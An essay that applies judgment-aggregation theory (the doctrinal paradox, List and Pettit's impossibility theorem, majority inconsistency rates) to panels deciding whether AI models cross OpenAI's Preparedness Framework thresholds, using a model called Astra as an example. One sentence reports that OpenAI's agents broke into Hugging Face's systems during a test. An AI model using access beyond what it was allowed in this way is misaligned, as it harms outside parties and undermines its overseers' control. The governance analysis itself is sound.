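# Aggregating yes-or-no verdicts on whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold

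## Capability thresholds, panels and yes-or-no findings

A capability threshold is a written description of a dangerous ability that an AI model might have. The developer promises to apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches that level. A determination is the official yes-or-no finding on whether a model has crossed the threshold. It usually depends on several smaller questions, such as whether the model helps more than existing tools do, whether a beginner can use that help, and whether it is enough to cause the harm in question. A group of experts may split differently on each of these, and somebody then has to decide how to combine their answers into a single finding. Judgment aggregation, a field between philosophy, economics and law, studies this problem for courts, committees and other bodies that must answer connected yes-or-no questions.

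OpenAI's thresholds are good examples because they are short and public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research on the model itself). Each has a High and a Critical threshold, making six in total. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. It reaches Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

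### What a determination triggers

The consequences of a High finding depend on the category. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have security controls that meet a set standard, and must put safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against misbehavior by the model itself once the company uses it internally on a large scale. In self-improvement, a High finding requires only the security controls.

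A Critical finding restricts development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release anything. Under the 2025 rule for all three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first had to apply this part of the framework in August 2026, to a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. In response to this provisional finding, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored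 models. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

Some of that summer's delays had another cause. OpenAI attributed a two-week pause in certain training runs to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Astra was not involved, so the pause is weak evidence of how much delay a Critical finding causes by itself.

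### From graded evidence to yes or no

Before deployment, every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests. Each test has what OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the dangerous level. The scores go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them together with everything else it knows, such as how sound the test methods were. None of this evidence is itself a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model has crossed the danger threshold. The group can find that it has, find that it has not, or postpone the answer by asking for a "deep dive" (attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, evaluations by outsiders).

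A low score is not conclusive either. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get better performance from it.

The cyber models of 2026 show how a gradual rise in scores can produce a single change in rating. ExploitGym is a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a specified vulnerability in a remote target. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and the other two as Critical. The scores rise by about ten points and then by six, while the rating changes once. The definition of Critical describes things a model can do and contains no score, so there is no cut-off to find between 32% and 42%. People have to judge whether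 the scores and the other evidence meet that description.

Threshold findings are yes-or-no rather than graded mostly because a release either waits for the safeguards or goes ahead. OpenAI's earlier framework had "low" and "medium" levels, but the 2025 version dropped them on the ground that they had played no operational part in the work. OpenAI does commit to starting on safeguards when a model only looks likely to cross a threshold, and the August measures for Astra came before the formal finding. But each of these steps is still something the company either does or doesn't do.

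A better measure of capability would not remove the need for a yes-or-no finding. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, proposes shared thresholds for the whole industry based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is measured on a continuous scale, but developers would still have to stop at successive points on it and show sufficient safeguards before going on. OpenAI concedes that applying such standards will take "some degree of judgment".

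A model receives a separate determination for each threshold. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI treated the family's three models as High in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but found that none reached High in self-improvement or Critical in cybersecurity. In the earlier card for GPT-5, OpenAI likewise "decided to treat" one of the models as High in biology. This wording is a weaker claim than saying the model has the ability, but the same safeguards apply.

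### The logical form of two thresholds

Under OpenAI's one-sentence definition, a model crosses the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI counts assistance as counterfactual if it goes beyond what people could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

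The sentence can be read as three requirements:

- Extra help: the model's assistance goes meaningfully beyond the tools of 2021.
- Novices: people with only a basic technical background can use that assistance.
- Sufficiency: with that assistance, those people can create a known threat.

A model must meet all three requirements to cross the threshold. A model that helps only trained virologists fails the novice requirement. One that teaches novices only what a 2021 search engine would have taught them fails the extra-help requirement. One that gives novices new and usable advice but still leaves them well short of a weapon fails the sufficiency requirement. This division is an interpretation of OpenAI's sentence, not OpenAI's own, and another reader might reasonably find two or five requirements in it.

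The words "that assistance" matter because all three requirements must be true of the same help. Suppose a model gives experts advice that no 2021 tool could give, and an expert could use that advice to create a known threat, but the model gives beginners only clear explanations of what was already in textbooks. A panel that asked only whether the model offers new help, whether it helps novices and whether its help is enough to create a threat could answer yes to all three, even though the model has not crossed the threshold. Anyone who splits a threshold into separate questions has to word them so that together they mean the same as the original.

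The Critical threshold for cybersecurity has a different shape. OpenAI joins two descriptions with the word OR, in capitals:

- Zero-day exploits: the model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human stepping in. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.)
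- Novel attacks: when a person supplies nothing but a high-level goal, the model can work out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets and carry them out.

OpenAI made this split itself. *Path to Astra* lists the two descriptions as separate points, calls them "conditions", and states that either one is enough to cross the threshold. A model that fits both also crosses it.

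Each of the two descriptions contains several requirements. To meet the first, a model must both find the flaws and build the exploits, at every level of severity, in many systems, unaided. The full threshold is therefore two "and" lists joined by an "or", and how finely to divide it is again a choice. Some of the words are also open to interpretation. OpenAI's experts reported that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. Two people could accept every detail of that report and still disagree about whether it shows the ability in "many" critical systems.

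Four of the six thresholds in OpenAI's framework contain an OR: both cyber thresholds, and the Critical thresholds for biology and self-improvement. The framework also has a numbered list of five conditions that must all hold for OpenAI to track a category of ability: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

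The 2025 wording still appears to be current, which is a little surprising because OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, with Astra already under suspicion, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, which The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described as a rewrite. The finding on Astra came out two weeks later, still under the old text, since the framework link in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* leads to the April 2025 release. The two conditions had not changed in substance, although the August and September restatements omit "tool-augmented", which describes the model in the first condition of the 2025 table.

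OpenAI has since changed the procedures around the thresholds. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. But in the same month, OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework to rate a new model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the 2025 thresholds.

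### The vocabulary of judgment aggregation

The separate questions on which a finding depends are its conditions, which the theoretical literature also calls premises. The verdict, or conclusion, is the answer to whether the model has crossed the threshold. A connecting rule fixes the verdict once the conditions have their answers. For the biological threshold the rule is "all must hold", and for the cyber threshold it is "any one suffices". With E, N and S for extra help, novices and sufficiency, Z and A for zero-day exploits and novel attacks, and V for "crossed", logicians would write the two rules as

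V ↔ (E ∧ N ∧ S) and V ↔ (Z ∨ A),

where ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

The agenda is the full list of questions a panel faces, including both the conditions and the verdict. A judgment set is one person's or the panel's answers to every question on the agenda. On the biological threshold, someone who answers yes to extra help, yes to novices, no to sufficiency and no to "crossed" has a consistent judgment set. If the last answer were yes, the set would break the connecting rule.

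| | High, biological and chemical | Critical, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | extra help, novices, sufficiency | zero-day exploits, novel attacks |
| Connecting rule | all must hold | any one suffices |
| Questions on the agenda | 4 | 3 |
| Possible judgment sets | 16 | 8 |
| Judgment sets that obey the rule | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, sets with the verdict "crossed" | 1 | 3 |

As the last row of the table shows, a single no on any condition blocks the finding for the biological threshold, while a single yes is enough to produce it for the cyber threshold. Once a person has answered all the conditions, the rule determines their verdict, so only half of the possible judgment sets obey it.

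An aggregation rule takes every member's judgment set and returns one judgment set for the panel. On a hypothetical panel of three specialists considering the cyber threshold, each specialist can hold any of four consistent sets, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations, and the rule has to give a result for each. One rule is to copy the chair's answers, which always gives a consistent result but ignores the other two specialists. Another is to take the majority answer to each question. OpenAI's actual framework gives the final say to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and then to company leadership, rather than to a vote.

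A panel can sometimes skip the conditions and report only a verdict, but the reasons for the verdict are also useful. OpenAI has committed to documenting its advisory group's reasoning as well as its decision. The safeguards can also depend on which condition a model meets, because stopping people from using a model to write exploits for unknown flaws requires different measures from stopping them from using it to run whole attacks. For Astra, OpenAI required protection against both.

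A panel that wants to give reasons therefore needs a method for combining its members' differing answers into one answer on each condition and one on the verdict, all consistent with the connecting rule. The obvious method, taking the majority on each question, can break that rule because the majorities on the conditions can contradict the majority on the verdict.

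## How a panel's majorities come to contradict each other

Three people and two conditions are enough to produce the contradiction. For example, a panel of three specialists, A, B and C, might have to decide whether a model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry. They agree that novices can use the model's help, but disagree about whether it is extra help and whether it is sufficient.

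A thinks both conditions hold. B agrees that the help is new but expects novices to fail even with it. C expects novices to succeed but thinks they could have done the same with 2021 tools. All three accept the connecting rule that both conditions must hold.

| Member | Extra help | Sufficiency | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 2–1 |

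Each condition passes by two votes to one, so by the connecting rule the model has crossed the threshold. But the panel also votes two to one that it has not. Theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, or the discursive dilemma. No member has reasoned badly, and each member's judgments are consistent. The contradiction arises because different members make up the two majorities. A and B accept the extra-help condition, A and C accept the sufficiency condition, and only A accepts both.

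List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, gives the exact condition. Write n for the size of the panel, n₁₁ for the number of members who accept both conditions, n₁₀ for those who accept only the first and n₀₁ for those who accept only the second. The majorities contradict each other if and only if

n₁₁ + n₁₀ > n/2, n₁₁ + n₀₁ > n/2, and n₁₁ < n/2.

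More than half the panel accepts each condition, but less than half accepts both. Ties don't count, because List lets the panel break them in whichever way keeps its answers consistent.

The majorities conflict only when a panel accepts both conditions but rejects the verdict "crossed." A panel can't accept the verdict while rejecting a condition, because anyone who votes "crossed" has accepted both conditions, so a majority for "crossed" is also a majority for each condition.

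Suppose the panel also disagrees about a third condition, novices, and that sufficiency now means that the help would be enough for someone able to use it. A rejects only sufficiency, B only extra help and C only novices. Every condition still passes by two to one, although all three members now vote "not crossed". A panel that voted on the conditions and derived the verdict from the results would announce a crossing that none of its members believes has happened. List gives an example with the same pattern.

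### When either condition is enough

A model crosses the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either develop zero-day exploits or plan and carry out novel attacks. Suppose panelist A thinks a model can do only the first, B thinks it can do only the second, and C thinks it can do neither.

| Member | Zero-day exploits | Novel attacks | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
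| C | no | no | no |
| Majority | no, 2–1 | no, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 |

A report that printed all three results would rate the model Critical while also stating that it fits neither description of Critical. This panel is invented, and OpenAI does not settle its ratings by vote. But a Critical finding can halt development, so if such a panel did decide, whether work stopped would depend on which votes were counted.

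As List points out, this is the same contradiction in mirror image. "Crossed if and only if at least one condition holds" is logically equivalent to "not crossed if and only if both conditions fail", so swapping yes and no throughout the cyber table gives the same pattern as the biological one. The swap also reverses the conflict, so on a threshold of this kind the votes on the conditions can imply "not crossed" while the vote on the verdict is "crossed", but never the reverse.

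Both tables depend on the fact that any two majorities on the same panel share at least one member, because each contains more than half the panel. If a rule links only two answers at a time, a member of both majorities holds both answers and obeys the rule, so the two majority results must be consistent. But "all must hold" also links three answers at once, because it forbids accepting both conditions and rejecting the verdict. Three majorities need not have a member in common. In the biological table, the three majorities are A and B, A and C, and B and C.

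Grandi (2018) proves a general result in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*: majority voting on each question always produces answers that satisfy the rule exactly when the rule can be written as a list of requirements that each link at most two answers.

### From Condorcet to expert committees

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet found a contradiction of this type in elections. Guilbaud (1952) reconstructs Condorcet's method in *Theories of the General Interest, and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*. Condorcet broke each voter's ranking of the candidates into judgments of the form "X is better than Y" and took the majority on each.

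In one of Condorcet's examples, with the numbers slightly changed by Guilbaud, 60 voters prefer Y to Z by 42 to 18, Z to X by 35 to 25, and X to Y by 33 to 27, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Guilbaud explains this in the same way as the overlap argument, by pointing out that the three majorities are distinct and no voter belongs to all of them. Condorcet nevertheless advised assemblies facing complicated decisions to take each member's vote on every component proposition and not on the result alone.

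Others came closer to the modern version. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) credits the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who studied the reliability of court judgments in the 1830s, and R. Vacca, who wrote about individual opinions and collective decisions in an Italian journal of legal philosophy in 1921. Guilbaud extended Condorcet's problem from preferences to opinions of all kinds and, according to *Guilbaud's 1952 theorem on the logical problem of aggregation*, proved a theorem about dictatorship that anticipated the later literature.

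The modern debate began with the American legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who studied how courts with several judges reach decisions. Dietrich and Mongin (2010) point out in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* that Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article raised the general problem but did not yet formulate the paradox, although many authors trace the paradox to it. Kornhauser named the paradox in 1992, and he and Sager made it central to their work in 1993.

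Their standard example is a breach of contract. The defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and three judges divide on these two questions exactly as A, B and C do in the biological table. Kornhauser and Sager saw a case for voting directly on damages, which counts each judge's overall conclusion, and a case for voting on the two questions, which ties the court's decision to legally recognised reasons.

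It is less clear how often real courts have run into the problem. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, calls the contract case a toy example and thinks the real cases that Kornhauser and Sager examined are too intricate to be strikingly paradoxical. However, *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) presents *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case about a possibly coerced confession, as a real instance.

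Mongin also thinks that Kornhauser and Sager were first concerned with consistency over time. Three judges might decide separately, and a later judge would then have to choose whether to follow their answers on the issues or on the outcome. On this reading, the contradiction can arise without a vote or even a meeting. An official who reads separate reports from three specialists and adopts the prevailing opinion on each question can end up with the same contradiction. So the problem is relevant even to a framework like OpenAI's, which does not rely on a vote.

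In 2001, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the problem extends to any group that wants to base its decisions on reasons, including review panels, economic regulators, political parties, unions and churches, and he renamed it the discursive dilemma. Most authors use the two names interchangeably, but Mongin distinguishes them. Kornhauser and Sager described a clash between two methods of voting, whereas Pettit, in later work with Christian List, described a contradiction within a single set of answers, including the group's answer on the connecting rule.

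*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows that groups estimating quantities, rather than answering yes or no, can also reach inconsistent results if they take the average or the median on each question. Suppose one specialist expects 200 attempts at misuse with a 1% success rate, and so 2 successes, while another expects 100 attempts with a 3% success rate, and so 3 successes. Their average figures are 150 attempts, a 2% success rate and 2.5 successes, which are inconsistent because 2% of 150 is 3.

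### When members disagree about the rule

So far every member has accepted the same connecting rule. If the panel also votes on the rule, members can disagree about it, and their disagreement can create a contradiction that would not otherwise arise.

Suppose A and B both think that the model gives extra help and that this help is sufficient, while C accepts only that it gives extra help. If all three count the threshold as crossed when both conditions hold, a majority accepts each condition and a majority votes "crossed", so the results are consistent. But suppose A reads OpenAI's definition as also requiring, for instance, that the model help novices obtain materials, and thinks the model fails this requirement. A then joins C in voting "not crossed", so the panel accepts both conditions by majority but rejects "crossed".

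| Member | Extra help | Sufficiency | "Crossed if and only if both hold" | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 3–0 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 2–1 |

The panel now accepts both conditions and the rule, yet rejects the verdict that follows from them. Dietrich and Mongin describe the opposite case, in which a panel takes majority votes on the conditions and the verdict, infers its view of the rule from the results, and may then have to reject a rule that every member accepts. This would happen with the votes in the biological table, because a yes on both conditions and a no on the verdict contradict the rule that A, B and C all accept.

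Mongin doubts that the rule belongs on the agenda. Legal doctrine may be more like a command than a statement that is true or false, and even if it is a statement, a court need not settle it by the method it uses for the facts of a case.

Classical logic also creates a difficulty, because in it "if and only if" means only that two statements are both true or both false. If a model meets both conditions and has crossed the threshold, then "crossed if and only if both hold" is true of it, and so is "crossed if and only if at least one holds". Two specialists with quite different rules could therefore cast identical votes about it. Dietrich and Mongin suggest that the doctrine should instead describe what would follow if the conditions were met, which requires a richer logic.

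These objections seem to me only partly right for a developer's framework, because the company writes the rule and a panel that applies it shouldn't vote it down.

The members can still disagree about what a threshold's words mean. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by competing interpretations of language from those caused by incomplete or conflicting information. More testing could show whether novices succeed with a model's help, but not how many systems count as "many" in the definition of Critical. A panel would do better to settle what "many" means before it votes on any model.

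### How often it happens

The simplest estimate treats every judgment set as equally likely. With three members and two conditions, there are again 64 combinations. On the biological threshold, a contradiction requires one member who accepts both conditions, one who accepts only extra help and one who accepts only sufficiency. The members can fill these roles in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the chance of a contradiction is 6/64, or about 9%.

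The chance of a contradiction can also be found by subtraction, for a panel of any odd size. Whenever a majority votes "crossed", a majority also accepts each condition, so the chance of a contradiction is the chance that both conditions win majorities minus the chance that "crossed" does. For three members this is 16/64 − 10/64 = 6/64, or about 9%. For five it is 256/1,024 − 106/1,024 = 150/1,024, or about 15%.

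As the panel grows very large, the chance that its majorities contradict each other approaches 1/4. Each condition has an even chance of winning a majority, independently of the other, so both win one a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both conditions, so the verdict almost never wins a majority. The figures are the same for the cyber threshold because it only swaps yes and no.

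Real experts who look at the same evidence will not spread themselves evenly over the possible answers. List therefore calculates the chance for other distributions, on the assumption that members judge independently and have the same probabilities of holding each judgment set. Some of his results, rounded, are as follows:

| Accept both / only first / only second / neither | 3 members | 11 | 31 | 101 | 1,501 |
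|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20% | 11% | 32% | 50% | 71% | over 99% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11% | 12% | 36% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9% | 12% | 34% | 44% | 42% | 22% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1% | 22% | 62% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |

List proves that, as the panel grows, the chance of contradictory majorities approaches 1 if each member is more likely than not to accept each condition but less likely than not to accept both. The chance approaches 0 if each member is more likely than not to accept both, or more likely than not to reject a particular condition. This follows from the law of large numbers, because in a big enough panel the share of members who hold each set of judgments settles close to the probability that any one member holds it.

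These limits are a poor guide to small panels. The rows that start with 49% and 51% have opposite limits, but their chances of contradiction are almost identical with three members. For a panel of that size, the chance is six times the product of the first three percentages in a row, which can't exceed 2/9, or about 22%, whatever the probabilities are. In a small committee of independent members with similar leanings, a contradiction is therefore a realistic possibility but not the usual outcome.

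The chance of a contradiction also depends on whether the model has actually crossed the threshold. Suppose each specialist has a 65% chance of judging each condition correctly, and judges the two independently. If both conditions hold, about 65% of a large panel will accept each one, but only about 42% (65% × 65%) will accept both. As the panel grows, it becomes almost certain that a majority will accept each condition while a majority denies that both hold. List shows that this happens whenever both conditions hold and each member's accuracy on each condition is between 50% and √0.5, or about 71%. Above that, the chance of a contradiction approaches 0 as the panel grows.

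If at least one condition fails, the chance also goes to 0, provided the members are right more often than not. The pattern is the same but weaker on a panel of three. At 65% accuracy, the chance of a contradiction is about 13% if both conditions hold, 7% if one holds and 4% if neither does. So on a threshold that requires every condition, contradictions are most likely for models that have in fact crossed it, while on the cyber threshold they are most likely for models that fit neither description.

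The more conditions a threshold has, the more accurate panel members must be to avoid the contradiction. When three conditions all hold, the members of a large panel must be right about each one more than about 79% of the time, and this figure rises towards 100% as conditions are added. This is a reason not to divide a threshold into more conditions than the evidence requires.

The weak point in these figures is the assumption that members are independent and alike. Specialists on a safety panel would probably read the same test report, and some would be stricter than others. Liu and Xia relax the assumption with a method called smoothed analysis. An imaginary adversary chooses each member's leanings from a permitted range, in any combination, and the method then adds independent random noise to each member's answers. Liu and Xia calculate how likely a contradiction is under the worst choice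 and under the most favourable one.

Liu and Xia find that, for any connecting rule and any fixed quotas, the likelihood of a contradiction behaves in one of four ways as the panel grows. It is exactly zero, shrinks exponentially with the number of members n, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some fixed level. The 1/√n case arises only when the verdict repeats or reverses a single condition. When a panel of three or more takes majority votes on a threshold with two real conditions, the likelihood either shrinks exponentially or stays above some fixed level.

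Two of their examples show the difference. If each member has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both conditions, the likelihood of a contradiction falls exponentially as the panel grows. If some members have a 32% chance of accepting both, a 32% chance of accepting only the first and a 32% chance of accepting only the second, and the rest are equally likely to hold any of the four judgment sets, the likelihood does not approach zero. The theorem requires every member to have at least a small chance of giving each possible set of answers. Because it describes what happens as panels grow, it does not give the probability of a contradiction in a committee of five.

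There is very little data to test this against. Liu and Xia attribute the shortage to the fact that such votes tend to be rare, private and high-stakes. List cites a study of a 1990 referendum in California, in which voters accepted two of three related environmental proposals and rejected the third. Fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. This shows that few people may support the full set of outcomes when a majority decides each one separately. It was not a doctrinal paradox, because no verdict depended on the three answers.

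### Panels whose members line up

There is one pattern of disagreement under which the contradiction can't arise. A panel has unidimensional alignment if its members can stand in a single line so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are at one end and all those who answer no are at the other. The dividing point can differ from question to question, but the order of the members has to stay the same. This panel of five satisfies the condition:

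| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra help | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sufficiency | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Crossed? | yes | yes | no | no | no |

With an odd number of members, the majority on each question includes the middle member, because a group that starts at one end of the line and contains more than half the members must reach the middle. The majority's answers therefore match the middle member's. Here member 3 accepts extra help, rejects sufficiency and votes "not crossed", and so does the panel. Because the middle member's judgments are consistent, the panel's are too.

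A, B and C in the biological table can't form such a line. C alone rejects extra help, B alone rejects sufficiency, and A alone votes "crossed". Anyone who is alone on a question has to stand at an end of the line, and the three of them can't share two ends.

For a threshold with two conditions that must both hold, the members fail to line up only if at least one accepts both conditions, at least one accepts only the first and at least one accepts only the second. On the cyber threshold, they fail to line up if at least one accepts neither description, at least one accepts only zero-day exploits and at least one accepts only novel attacks. A panel whose members do not line up may still have consistent majorities. If ten members accept both conditions, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second, majorities accept each condition and agree that the threshold has been crossed.

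A panel's members would probably line up from strictest to least strict if a single underlying difference explained most of their disagreements. For example, they might agree on which condition is harder to meet and differ only in how much proof they want, or in how far they think users could push a model beyond its test scores.

Panels of specialists from different fields are less likely to fit this pattern. A virologist might doubt that a model's advice is enough to make a pathogen, while an expert on information tools might doubt that the advice is new. On a cyber panel, someone who builds exploits and someone who plans whole operations could each recognise only the danger closest to their own work. Developers have good reason to want this variety of expertise, but it makes the three-way split more likely. No one can know whether the members line up until they have answered, so a developer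 that chooses a voting method in advance has to plan for cases where they don't.

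## Why no voting rule avoids the problem completely

A panel whose majorities contradict each other cannot, in general, solve the problem by switching to another rule, such as a two-thirds majority. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) sets out requirements that most people would want a fair rule to meet, and proves that no rule can meet them all when a panel has to decide on two conditions and on whether both hold.

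Let J₁, …, Jₙ be the members' judgment sets, F the aggregation rule, and D the set of all judgment sets that answer every question and obey the connecting rule.

- Universal domain: the rule must give a result however the members disagree, provided that each member's own answers are complete and consistent. F(J₁, …, Jₙ) exists for every choice of J₁, …, Jₙ from D.
- Complete and consistent output: the panel must answer every question without contradicting itself. F(J₁, …, Jₙ) always belongs to D.
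- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view. F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(K₁, …, Kₙ) whenever K₁, …, Kₙ are the same judgment sets in a different order.
- Systematicity: whether the panel accepts a claim depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every claim. There is a single function f such that the panel accepts a claim φ if and only if f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1, where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member i accepts φ and 0 otherwise.

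Under systematicity, "crossed" and "not crossed" are two claims that a panel must decide by the same rule, so it cannot require more votes for "crossed" than for "not crossed".

### The proof for two conditions

Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the panel's verdict on a claim depends only on how many members support it. If two claims have equally many supporters, the panel must therefore accept both or reject both. List and Pettit construct a panel that cannot do this without contradicting itself.

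Take the biological threshold, reduced again to extra help and sufficiency, and a panel with an odd number of members n, at least three. The members divide like this:

| Number of members | Extra help | Sufficiency | "Not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | yes |
| (n − 3)/2 | no | no | yes |
| (n − 1)/2 | yes | yes | no |
| Supporters in total | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

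All three claims have the same number of supporters, so the panel must accept all of them or none, and it contradicts itself either way. If it accepts them, it says that the help is extra and sufficient, but that the two conditions are not both met. If it rejects them, it must accept their opposites, because it has to answer every question. It then says that both conditions are met, but that the help is neither extra nor sufficient.

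With three members, this is the panel of A, B and C from the biological table. The argument does not depend on (n + 1)/2 being a majority, so it also applies to every other quota. On a panel of five, for instance, three members support each claim and two support its opposite. Neither side reaches two-thirds, so a two-thirds rule leaves all three questions unanswered.

The problem is simpler to show for a panel with an even number of members. Suppose half vote "crossed" and half vote "not crossed". The two claims have equal support, so the panel must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. Giving the chair a casting vote would break anonymity, and counting a tie as "not crossed" would break systematicity. Ties are not the root cause, because the problem also arises for odd panels, which can't tie.

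Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later strengthened the theorem. In Mongin's presentation, they replace anonymity with the much weaker requirement that no member be a dictator, meaning someone whose judgment set always becomes the panel's. The theorem therefore holds even when members have very unequal influence.

A companion article, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004), compares the result with two older theorems about elections. In 1952 Kenneth May showed that majority voting is the only method that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions when a group chooses between two alternatives. With three or more alternatives, majorities can form Condorcet's cycles, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings avoids such difficulties without violating some basic condition. List and Pettit's theorem instead applies when a group answers several connected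 yes-or-no questions. They argue that neither their theorem nor Arrow's is a simple consequence of the other.

### Which requirement to give up

Real groups do reach consistent decisions, so they must be giving up at least one of the requirements. List and Pettit discuss each requirement in turn.

A group can give up universal domain if its members never disagree in ways that make the group's verdicts inconsistent, for example because they can always be ordered from strictest to least strict. Discussion might bring their views close enough for this.

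A group can give up anonymity by giving one person authority. That person's judgments might always become the group's, or might count only when the votes conflict, and the other members might have a right of appeal. OpenAI's framework is somewhat like this, since the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and then company leadership have the final say. This literature calls a person a "dictator" if the group's answers always match theirs, even if that person may have listened carefully to everyone else first.

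A group can also give up completeness. It could accept an answer, whether yes or no, only when every member gives it, and leave all other questions open. Its answers would always be consistent, because every member would hold all of them. But List and Pettit expect that most such groups could not get anything done, and a developer waiting to release a model needs an answer. They see even less use in accepting contradictory findings, which could not guide anyone's actions.

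The remaining condition is systematicity, which List and Pettit concede is demanding and Mongin thinks has only technical advantages. It treats a verdict and the reasons for it as interchangeable, although the reasons are supposed to support the verdict and not the other way round. Later theorists therefore asked how much of the result still holds without it.

### The canonical theorem

Their replacement for systematicity, called independence, still requires the panel's answer on each claim to depend only on the members' answers on that claim, but it lets the method vary between claims. For example, a panel could require a simple majority on extra help, two-thirds on sufficiency and unanimity on the verdict.

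The later theorem adds the mild requirements that no member is a dictator and that the panel accepts any claim every member accepts (unanimity preservation). Whether a rule can satisfy all the requirements depends on the logical links between the questions on the agenda.

Theorists describe these links using minimally inconsistent sets, which are sets of answers that contradict each other but become consistent if any one answer is removed. If both conditions must hold, "extra help", "sufficient" and "not crossed" form such a set. An answer p conditionally entails an answer q if some minimally inconsistent set contains both p and the opposite of q, and p is not itself the opposite of q. This means that q follows from p once the panel has given certain other answers. For example, "extra help" conditionally entails "crossed", because "crossed" follows once the panel also accepts "sufficient".

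Two properties of an agenda then matter:

- Path-connected (some authors say "totally blocked"): a chain of conditional entailments leads from every answer on the agenda to every other answer.
- Even-number negatable: some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent if one reverses two of its answers.

If an agenda has both properties, every rule that satisfies universal domain, complete and consistent output, independence and unanimity preservation is a dictatorship. If either property is missing and the panel has at least three members, some rule without a dictator meets these requirements. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls this the canonical theorem and credits it to several teams. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved an early version in 2002, and Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, proved the version given here. Franz Dietrich and Christian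 List also proved that the two properties force a dictatorship. Rankings of candidates form an agenda with both properties, so Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows as a special case.

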